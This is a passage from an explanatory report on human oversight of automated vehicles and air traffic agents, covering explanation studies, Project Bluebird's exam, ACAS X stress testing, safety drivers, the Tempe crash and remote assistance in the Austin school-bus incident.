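A study can also report better decisions overall while people miss more faults. Suppose a controller receives 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are sound and 100 are dangerous. Without explanations, the controller accepts 80% of each kind. With merely persuasive explanations, the controller accepts 95% of each.

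| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 720 | 855 |
| Dangerous suggestions rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 740 | 860 |
| Dangerous suggestions accepted | 80 | 95 |

The controller makes 120 more correct decisions but accepts 15 more dangerous suggestions. An average that weights every decision equally would show this as a success.

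Controlled studies outside mobility have found this kind of over-reliance. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, and did not improve their results more than the AI's answers alone did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices using a model's predictions. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but people shown a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Neither task resembles driving or traffic control, and most participants were not experts in the tasks. Still, the second study is a reason not to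 assume that people who can predict a model's output will catch its mistakes.

Mobility studies offer more limited evidence in favour of explanations. The online studies of CW-Net found that explanations improved people's predictions of what a car would do. Procter and colleagues looked at whether controllers watching Project Bluebird's agents could judge the agents' choice of relevant aircraft and make sense of the plans, and at how transparency affected trust. These sessions were meant to improve the displays. They produced examples of faults that controllers diagnosed, but did not measure how many more faults controllers found with the displays than without them.

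Usefulness also depends on when people see the explanation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* recommends its detailed replay of an agent's decisions for training and validation, but warns that showing this much detail during routine work would burden controllers unnecessarily. Finding that a display helps people in an unhurried review therefore does not show that it would help someone managing live traffic.

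### Designing a sound study

A better study would randomly assign professionals to two groups. Both would watch the same simulated scenes and stop the system whenever they thought it was about to do something unsafe. One group would see explanations, and the control group would see neutral text of the same length, such as the road type and speed limit.

The researchers would plant known faults in some scenes. They might use eight faulty scenes with a correct explanation, eight with a plausible but wrong one, and about 80 in which the system behaves properly. Some of the fault-free scenes should also have wrong explanations, or participants could learn that a strange explanation always means a fault. If explanations are useful, the first group should catch more faults than the control group when the explanation is correct. If it catches fewer when the explanation is wrong, the difference measures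 over-reliance. The fault-free scenes show whether people are simply stopping the system more often.

Such a study needs more participants than most studies in this field have had. Suppose the control group catches half the faults and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If all the judgements were independent, each group would need about 90, or 12 people judging eight faults each. But someone who is careful with one fault tends to be careful with the others, and with a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgements, each group would need about 28 people. The studies of ship's officers and of the fault planted in a simulated car fell well short of that.

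In air traffic control, researchers also have to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice itself. In the MUFASA project, controllers accepted advice more often when it matched their own solutions, and the later MAHALO experiments examined this conformance alongside transparency. If the explained advice is also the more familiar advice, higher acceptance is weak evidence that the explanation helped. Studies should vary explanation and familiarity independently and include some familiar advice that is wrong.

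Planted faults will still be far more common in such a study than real faults are in operation, so participants will probably be more alert than usual. The comparison between groups remains fair, but participants will probably catch a larger share of faults than they would in normal work.

### Whether safe driving requires explanations

Reviews of the field make a stronger claim than these studies support. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* that explainable AI is "fundamental" to meeting the requirements for safe and trustworthy driving, though explanations are not sufficient by themselves. Their survey covers models that are interpretable by design, simpler stand-in models, monitoring, explanations for users, and validation.

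They reach this conclusion before they survey the studies. They base it on European ethics guidelines and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, which together list data protection, robustness, accountability and human oversight among their requirements. The guidelines also include transparency, and the framework includes that systems be "explainable and interpretable", so explanations would be expected to help meet these requirements. A claim about safety would need a count of studies in which explanations reduced collisions or helped people catch faults, and the conclusion does not rest on one.

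In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) present case studies to support their belief that explanations can make driving safer. But they acknowledge that earlier work on end-to-end driving mainly aimed to increase public trust and transparency, and that researchers had not rigorously explored how explanations affect safety.

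Kuznietsov and colleagues also argue that investigators and courts may need explanations to trace why a car acted as it did and decide who was responsible. That is a good reason to want explanations even if they never help a safety driver brake sooner, but it makes faithfulness more important. If a car hits an obstacle after generating a written explanation that it would stop, an investigator who relies on that explanation may look for a fault in the brakes when the planner never sent a braking command.

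## Having experts examine the system before release

Explanations can help an expert understand a fault in a case they are already studying, but before release somebody also has to judge whether the whole system is good enough to use. Two experienced controllers who each watch a demonstration may reach opposite conclusions, because they may see different traffic and care about different things. In an examination, the organisers therefore decide in advance which skills count, which scenarios every candidate system faces, how to mark each skill, and what happens to a candidate that fails. They also have several assessors mark the same performance independently, which shows how much the result depends on the assessor.

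Experts already examine human air traffic controllers in this way. Project Bluebird adapted the Basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers and called the result Machine Basic Training.

### Adapting a course for trainees

The NATS course follows legal requirements set by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. Carvell and colleagues started from the 39 objectives that the college tests in practical exercises, leaving out subjects such as aviation law that it tests in written and oral exams. In workshops, controllers and instructors turned these objectives into detailed descriptions of behaviour.

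Machine Basic Training covers four of the six competencies that the college grades:

- **Safety** means ensuring separation as well as keeping to the minimum distances.
- **Controlling** means giving effective instructions, such as turning one aircraft behind another in time for it to climb.
- **Planning** means spotting future conflicts and preparing for them early.
- **Coordination** means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

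The team left out communication because the agents send instructions as data instead of speaking on the radio. It also left out human factors, such as a trainee's attitude and resilience after a mistake. The team plans to work out a machine equivalent of these later.

An exam consists of three half-hour runs on the hidden exercises. An instructor watches each run, grades every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report giving the evidence for each grade. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

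There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. The candidate must be satisfactory in every competency, so excellent coordination can't make up for poor safety, as it could if the assessor added up the marks.

Because so much depends on judgement, Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The team calls this agreement strong, and it was far higher than when they shuffled the scores. Instructors were as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees.

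Still, at a reliability of 0.59, one instructor's opinion can considerably affect the result. A standard formula suggests that averaging the marks of three such instructors would raise the reliability to about 0.81, and averaging seven would raise it to about 0.91, so it would be worthwhile to have several instructors mark every exam run. The instructors also work for NATS, which helps to build the agents. It is reassuring that they were willing to fail the agents, but a company about to release a product would have a stronger reason to hope for a pass.

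### The airspace in software

The exams take place in a digital twin, a software model of a real system that draws on data from that system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the 32 sectors controlled from the London Area Control Centre. It can replay any of more than 20 million flights recorded since 2016, or show current traffic from a live feed. When an agent takes over a sector, the software simulates the aircraft there and varies their speeds and climb rates the way they vary in recorded flights, so the agent can't succeed by memorising exactly how each aircraft will move.

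For the exam, the twin uses the college's fictional sector, Medway, and imitates the college's simulator. To check the match, the team replayed instructions trainees had given at the college and compared the aircraft's positions in the twin with those in the simulator. Instructors had advised that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the required separation, would be unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. Average errors in the three exam exercises were at most 0.26 nautical miles and 37 feet. In the worst exercise, 7.9% of aircraft exceeded a threshold, and the team checked each of them individually.

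This is good evidence that the agents faced the same problems as the trainees. It does not show that either simulator matches real traffic.

### What the assessors found

Hawk, which follows experts' rules, and Falcon, which searches for efficient flight paths, took the exam in January 2025. Hawk's developers then revised the system, and it took the exam again in August.

| Agent and exam | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
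|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on its search. After Hawk missed exit levels three times in January, its developers gave those levels higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its level. The January report also criticised Hawk for making short-term plans without always considering the wider traffic picture. Its developers made it detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, and the August assessor noticed the difference. The reports were more useful to developers than a grade alone because they identified what to change.

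The twin automatically counts losses of separation, but none occurred, so the count did not show why both agents failed on safety. Assessors found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation. One report on Hawk listed six such failures and an unsafe instruction "with retrospective headings applied", which seems to mean that Hawk allowed an aircraft to move before giving the headings that made the move safe. The twin also includes indicators of assured safety, and developers could check against the instructors' grades whether these detect the same faults.

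*Exploring the potential of AI*, published by the air navigation industry's trade body, CANSO, describes an agent that had trouble with long-term planning and teamwork for a reason that wouldn't apply to a trainee. Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had limited how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He concludes that the design was sound and that the problem was processing power. That may explain the planning, but it is less convincing for the safety grades, since Hawk's remained unsatisfactory even after its planning had improved.

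Cannon says that "a pass or fail wasn't the aim" of the trial. That is reasonable for research, but failing an exam before release needs to have a consequence. Trainees who do not complete the course can't move on to advanced training. Under an equivalent rule for machines, an unsatisfactory safety grade would stop a system's release until a revised version passed.

### The limits of a basic course

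Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to a passing grade and say that current agents are nearing human performance in routine scenarios. The exam results support only the narrower claim that Hawk has reached the standard of a trainee on a first course in three of four competencies, but not in the most important one.

Even a full pass would not show that an agent could control real traffic, because people who pass the course still need advanced training before they can work as controllers. The machine version is also easier in some respects. Coordination agreements are fixed in advance, developers can turn off the wind if an agent can't handle it, and agents do not have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors.

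The results also do not show how well a learned policy would do. Project Bluebird has developed five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning, but the published exam results cover only Hawk and Falcon, neither of which learned from data. The exam can accept any kind of agent, so it could also be used to test learned ones.

### Searching for likely failures

Instructors can judge only the situations they see, and a few exercises may include none of the rare combinations of events that make a system fail. Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to look for those combinations in a simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, the airliner collision warning system whose penalties experts had tuned over many rounds.

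The search plays the part of an opponent. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and tries to bring about a near mid-air collision. Almost any system will fail if the disturbances are extreme enough, so the search also has to prefer likely ones. It receives three kinds of reward:

- At each step, it receives log *p*(*x* | *s*), where *p* is the probability density of disturbance *x* in situation *s*.
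- If the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, it receives a large fixed reward.
- If the encounter ends safely, it loses *d*, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the search favours the most probable sequence. Suppose one route to a near-collision needs three events with a probability of 0.1 each, while another needs two events with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.001. The logarithms add up to −6.9 and −8.3, so the search favours the route with three moderately unlikely events, which is four times as probable. Before the search has found any failure, the distance penalty guides it by showing which attempts came closest.

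The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible sequences. It explores high-scoring branches more often but keeps trying new ones. The FAA had supplied ACAS X as finished software whose internal workings the team could not see, so the search controlled only the random numbers that drove the simulator. Reusing the same numbers reproduces the encounter, so experts can replay any failure exactly.

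Of 100 searches on encounters between two aircraft, 18 found a near mid-air collision, as did 25 of 100 searches with three aircraft. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search. The encounters began in situations likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and the search was designed to cause one, so these results are not failure rates for ACAS X in service.

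The clearest fault involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that when one climbs the other does not. In rare cases, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X then instructed all three to follow the same climb rate, and they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. When Lee and colleagues reported this, the developers said they already knew of the problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

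Other failures required judgement. In some, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. ACAS X could guard against this by alerting earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues thought such manoeuvres were even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the warning about nearby traffic that pilots would already have received. The search can rank failures by probability, but people who know how pilots behave have to check whether the probabilities are believable.

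The results went to the development team and contributed to the certification case for ACAS X. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted the system in September 2018.

### Sorting failures for experts to read

A successful search for failures can find more than anyone can study. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) worked with 10,000 simulated ACAS X encounters, 863 of which ended in a near mid-air collision. Each recording held 77 quantities, measured every second for 50 seconds. An expert would need a long time to find what those 863 encounters had in common.

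The team sorted them with a grammar-based decision tree. An ordinary decision tree splits data with simple tests, such as whether the climb rate is below some value at a particular second. A grammar-based tree can test a whole recording, for example by checking whether an alert was ever active while the pilot was responding. The grammar is a set of rules for building these tests, and software can translate each test into English.

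To choose a question, the algorithm looks for the lowest value of

*f* = *w*₁*I* + *w*₂*N*

Here *I* measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, *N* is the complexity of the question, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each one counts. A group split evenly between near-collisions and safe encounters adds 0.5 to *I*, a group split 90 to 10 adds 0.18, and a group of only one kind adds nothing. The penalty on complexity keeps the questions short enough to read.

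One of the resulting trees had six categories of near-collision. In one, the aircraft stayed vertically separated until one accelerated towards the other at the last moment. In another, they crossed altitudes without an alert and then turned back towards each other. In a third, one pilot received an alert just before the aircraft crossed altitudes, so the response brought them closer together. An expert can decide whether each pattern is realistic and whether the system should handle it differently, without reading hundreds of recordings. The ACAS X team used the results in development.

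The categories are approximate. The trees classified 95.87% of encounters correctly, but a tree that always predicted a safe outcome would have been right 91.37% of the time. The published averages imply that the trees recognised about 84% of the near-collisions, and that more than a quarter of the encounters they labelled as near-collisions were safe. Experts should therefore also look at the failures that fit no category, since the trees may have missed a pattern.

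Later work suggests that rule lists may be easier to read than trees. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) found that ordinary decision trees produced 40% more rules than a method that learns rules directly. The paper also warns against judging a test method only by the number of failures it finds, since an engineer learns little more from fifty versions of the same last-second swerve than from one.

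### Choosing cases and testing for machine faults

Three half-hour runs are a small sample. If a serious fault appeared in one session out of 20, there would be an 86% chance of it appearing in none of the three runs. Developers can run many more sessions automatically, since the digital twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed. At that rate, one copy could complete about 2,400 half-hour sessions in a day.

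Instructors can't mark 2,400 sessions, so someone other than the developer, who might unintentionally favour successes, should select which ones they see. A fairer selection would combine the most likely failures found by search, a few examples from each failure category, and some sessions drawn at random. The random sessions matter because an automatic filter selects only for what it can measure. A filter based on losses of separation would have missed every safety fault that the assessors found in Hawk and Falcon.

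An exam is also a weaker test once a system's developers have seen the exercises. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk's August exam appears to have reused those from January, after its developers had read detailed reports on them. Some of Hawk's improvement may therefore be specific to those exercises. The twin can generate new scenarios with different traffic, weather and conflicts, so each exam could be new. Project Bluebird has also released an open-source version, *BluebirdATC*, so outside researchers can set their own tests.

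An exam designed for people leaves out many abilities that examiners can assume a person has. A trainee who can keep two aircraft separated can almost certainly still do so when the scene is rotated by 90 degrees, but a learned policy might not. Examiners can test this by rotating scenarios, renaming aircraft or slightly changing their speeds, and checking that the quality of control stays the same. They should also delay or remove some of the system's data, and run the system on the computers it will use in service to reveal any shortage of processing power. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that emergencies such as radio failures still have to be set up by hand in the digital twin, so examiners need to include them deliberately.

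Even together, these tests would not prove that a system is safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, points out that stress tests give no guarantees because they do not cover every possible scenario. This limitation also applies to the later uses of adaptive stress testing that the review lists, which include flight management systems, automated cars and large language models.

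### Checking the simulator against real traffic

A system can pass in simulation because the simulated conditions are easier than real ones. The ACAS X searches assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed an alert after a fixed delay of three or five seconds, so they could not find failures caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the alert. Developers can reduce this problem by also varying sensor errors and pilots' reactions in the search.

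They can also measure how far the simulator is from reality. Pepper and colleagues compared predicted and recorded descents of Boeing 737-800s over one week. The twin's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, 44% less than a standard industry model's. An error that large, if it lasted, would still use up 1,000 feet of vertical separation in less than two minutes. The twin deals with this partly by simulating a range of possible descents, and an agent should have to remain safe across all of them.

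Air traffic controllers can spot errors that developers would not think to measure. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that controllers who watched early trials pointed out aircraft entering from unrealistic directions and a sector with the wrong shape. They also describe plans for "shadow mode" trials in 2026, in which an agent would receive live traffic data but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft. Researchers would then compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

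Shadow mode exposes an agent to real traffic without risk, but it still needs a simulator. Once the agent decides to turn an aircraft that the human controller left alone, the real aircraft no longer shows what would have happened next. The results are therefore most reliable for the agent's early decisions and become less reliable as the simulated traffic diverges from the real traffic.

### Examining every update

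A pass applies only to the version the experts examined. Revising one part of a system can cause a failure in another, as when a Waymo release altered the effect of a school bus rule that had not changed. The ACAS X studies used several prototypes, so their near-collision counts do not apply to the finished system.

Lee and colleagues adapted stress testing for system updates. Their method runs two systems side by side with the same random numbers, and rewards the search when the new one fails and the old one does not. They used it to compare ACAS X, the new system, with TCAS, starting from 2,700 encounters and keeping the ten best results from each. Ten of the encounters led to near-collisions with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When the team swapped the two systems, 22 led to near-collisions with TCAS but not with ACAS X. ACAS X was safer overall, but an average would have hidden that it did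 worse in some encounters with fast climbs or descents because it tended to alert later.

After every update, developers could automatically rerun all the old scenarios and list those in which the system now behaves differently. They could then search for failures that the previous version avoided, and sort them into groups. Experts would review the changed behaviour and the groups of new failures, then mark the system on a fresh set of hidden exercises covering every competency, since an improvement in planning may have made safety worse. Any new safety failure would block the release until the developers had fixed it and repeated the tests.

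Having experts examine the system before every release would be expensive for a company that updates its software every few weeks. The company could save experts' time by automating the reruns and searches, and by grouping small changes into fewer releases. It should be more cautious about skipping the exam because a change looks minor, since the engineers who make that judgement rely on the same understanding of the system that the exam is meant to check.

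## Human help while the system is operating

People can still help a system once it is in service, but they have much less time than examiners had before release. A safety driver has to notice a problem and act within seconds. A remote assistant responds to a request from a vehicle that has usually stopped or slowed down. An air traffic controller accepts or rejects the system's suggestions.

| | Safety driver | Remote assistant | Controller receiving advice |
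|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often a second or two | Several seconds | 15 seconds in the MUFASA experiment, longer for planning |
| Information seen | The road itself and the feel of the car | Camera images and the vehicle's question or proposed plan | The traffic display and the suggestion |
| Final authority | The driver | The vehicle's software, which can reject the answer | The controller |

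The last row shows who formally has the final decision, which can differ from who decides in practice. The MUFASA controllers could reject any suggestion, but they accepted more of them when traffic was busy. A robotaxi company may design its software to reject bad advice, but this works only if the software can detect that the advice is bad.

### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty with relying on human help. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the machine and handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators who seldom do the task by hand lose their skill at it, yet must take over when something unusual has happened and the task is at its hardest. Bainbridge also pointed out that a person cannot check each decision in real time if the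 computer decides faster and uses more information.

Attention also fades when little happens. Norman Mackworth studied this for Britain's air force during the Second World War, because radar operators were missing faint signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People may overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, or follow advice that other information shows to be wrong. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a test of this with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had only their instruments, while others also had a computer aid that failed to report certain events. The instruments still showed these events. Students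 without the aid responded correctly to 97% of them, compared with 59% for students with the aid.

These effects can cancel out much of the benefit of better automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early test car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 hours and an alert safety driver misses 1% of them. One mistake then goes uncaught every 1,000 hours. A later version makes a dangerous mistake only every 1,000 hours, but the driver has grown used to smooth driving and misses half of them. One mistake now goes uncaught every 2,000 hours, which is half as often as before, even though the software makes mistakes only one-hundredth as often.

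### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one safety driver on board. The NTSB published its full report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated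 driving.

The safety driver was the only remaining safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one. A camera recorded the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings to check that drivers followed its rules. The company relied on drivers to make up for known weaknesses in its software, but did little to make sure they could.

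### What safety drivers report

For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies between March and July 2022. The drivers had driven professionally for 6.8 years on average. Twenty-four said that supervising an automated car took much more attention than driving. Few reported that their attention faded, and some said it increased with time, though one of them added that the work left him very tired by the end of the day.

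This seems to contradict the research on vigilance, but the drivers worked on busy city streets, usually for no more than an hour at a time, in cars that still made frequent mistakes. They also had a reason to say they paid attention, because eight said their companies would punish or dismiss them for an accident. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been reluctant to admit lapses. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how demanding the job is, but weaker evidence of how well people do it.

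The interviews also show that whether a driver takes over depends partly on company policy. One driver's company wanted drivers to be slower to take over, so that engineers could see what the car would do. Another driver's manager told the team to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Drivers followed such instructions when the risk was low but ignored them in an emergency. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. One driver admitted that he had occasionally let a car keep behaving strangely on an empty road, out of curiosity.

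To take over in time, a driver has to predict what the car will do. One driver said it had taken him about a year to get to know his car. Each software update can make some of that knowledge outdated, and drivers said engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed. A company could reduce this risk by showing drivers recordings of the new version's behaviour, especially its failures in simulation, before they supervise it in traffic.

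### Answering a vehicle's question

Remote assistance does not require anyone to watch one car for hours. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who wait for requests from the fleet instead of monitoring particular vehicles. A request goes through several steps:

1. The car's software encounters something ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes even when it could proceed without help.
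2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification.
3. The agent examines the situation and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The car's software, which has remained in control throughout, uses the answer or rejects it.

In February and March 2026, seven companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts about their remote staff. Waymo wrote that its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car resolves most questions before an agent replies. The simplest requests concern matters such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while more complex ones concern how to get around an obstacle. In one example, the car delayed taking an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

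Remote help can also show developers where a system is weak. Motional reports in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, after it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether remote interactions became less frequent overall. Motional can also train its system on paths that its agents have reviewed, much as developers use corrections from takeovers.

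The weakness of this arrangement is that the remote agent joins partway through a situation. For example, a safety driver will have seen a bus pull over and children walk towards it, while a remote agent may have only a few seconds of video and a question written in advance, without that street in mind.

### The school bus in Austin

The school bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how human help can go wrong. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, the westbound bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. According to the NTSB, an empty eastbound Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

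Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. Separate questions about the red lights and the stop arms, with "I can't tell" as a possible answer, would have distinguished these cases. The question was also about a fact, but the car used the answer as permission to go. An agent might look harder before answering "May the car pass this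 bus while children could be crossing?"

The NTSB has not published what the agent saw. The bus had strobing lights, so a still image could have caught them between flashes, and the Waymo's position or a passing car might have hidden part of the bus. Four drivers had already passed the bus by the time the agent answered. If the agent could see them, the agent may have taken this as a sign that the bus's signals were off.

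Connection delay is a less likely explanation for the agent's wrong answer. The stop arms were still out when the Waymo moved off, so the correct answer had not changed while the agent was replying. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on the senator's inquiry, questions whether the agent received outdated information and whether the agent held a US driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, whereas the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines.

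The report also raises the question of why the car followed unsafe advice, since all seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore it. The software can probably check some kinds of advice and not others. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the software can reject the path because the car's sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, the agent supplied the fact that the software was uncertain about, so the software may have had nothing to check the answer against. Waymo's safeguards against collisions were still working, but no collision was imminent. The law required the car to wait whether or not a child was in its path.

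### Whether advice should end a cautious stop

Even when agents are very accurate, their answers can be an unreliable basis for ending a stop. As a hypothetical example, suppose a car stops for a school bus and asks an agent whether the bus's signals are on. Suppose the signals are on in 95% of these cases and agents answer correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 requests, the signals are on in 950, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 19 of these. The signals are off in the other 50, and agents correctly answer "No" in 49. Of the 68 "No" answers, 19 are wrong, which is 28%. This share is high because "No" is rarely the right answer, so there are few correct "No" answers to outnumber the mistakes.

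One of the two possible errors is also much more serious than the other. An unnecessary wait holds up traffic for perhaps a minute, but a car that drives on when it should have waited could kill a child. This favours a rule under which the car follows advice to be more cautious immediately but needs further evidence before following advice to be less cautious. For example, the software might also have to detect that the stop arms have folded in, or a second person might have to agree.

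A complete ban on ending stops remotely would go too far, because a bus can break down with its lights on, and a car waiting behind it for an hour might block an ambulance. The company could let a senior agent end the stop after a set time, or it could send someone to the scene, as Motional may do when it cannot resolve a problem remotely.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) raised the same issue almost six weeks before the incident. The regulator asked Waymo what criteria the car or a remote agent could use to decide that the car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo designs and changes the screen its agents use.

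NHTSA had opened its investigation in October 2025 because of a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped for the bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. In a later email to Waymo, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, mentioned that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. Koopman thinks most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Waymo logs and audits every remote session, but the log shows only that an agent answered "No", so somebody has to compare the answer with the scene to find out that it was wrong.

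Waymo's December 2025 recall could not have prevented the January incident by itself. With the new software, NHTSA recorded, being in the bus's way was no longer enough reason for the car to drive on. The car in Austin stopped, and it moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) covers NHTSA's later review of the recall. That review is also looking for the causes of the incidents that followed the update, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. Remote assistance was involved in at least one of those incidents.

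The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026 and had published no further findings by early December. Koopman expected the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months. He also points out that Waymo had other options in the meantime, such as putting safety drivers in its Austin cars or using online services that track school buses to keep its cars away from the buses.

### What a second reviewer adds

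How much a second reviewer helps depends, as with combined ratings, on whether people make the same mistakes. In another invented example, cars stop for 10,000 school buses whose signals are on. Each reviewer wrongly answers "No" 2% of the time, and a car may go only if every reviewer answers "No".

| Arrangement | Cars wrongly released |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 |
| Two reviewers whose errors are independent | 4 |
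| Two reviewers who share half of their errors | 101 |
| Two reviewers who share all their errors | 200 |

If the errors are independent, the second reviewer also makes a mistake in only 2% of the 200 cases the first reviewer gets wrong, which leaves four errors. In the next row, both reviewers get the same 100 cases wrong because the image is poor. Each also makes 100 mistakes of their own among the other 9,900 cases, and they are both wrong in about one of these. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces the number of errors only from 200 to about 101, while doubling the work.

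Two reviewers are likely to make the same error if they see the same image, read the same ambiguous question and notice the same cars passing. The second reviewer may also agree with the first if the screen displays the first answer. A company can make their errors more independent by hiding that answer, showing the second reviewer a different camera view and asking a different question. It should then check whether this worked by sending both reviewers recorded cases with known answers and counting how often both get the same case wrong.

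A second reviewer also causes more needless waiting. If each reviewer wrongly thinks the signals are on in 2% of cases when they are off, one reviewer holds up 200 cars in 10,000 such cases, and two reviewers with independent errors hold up 396. The extra waiting is reasonable at a school bus, but probably not when the question is whether a passenger left a door open.

### What companies disclose about remote staff

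The letters to Senator Markey are the most detailed public account of who does this work. The table combines them with further answers the companies gave his staff.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way signal delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | No |
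| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from a tool for leaving a traffic lane |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position, and its operators can take control only when the car is almost stationary. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

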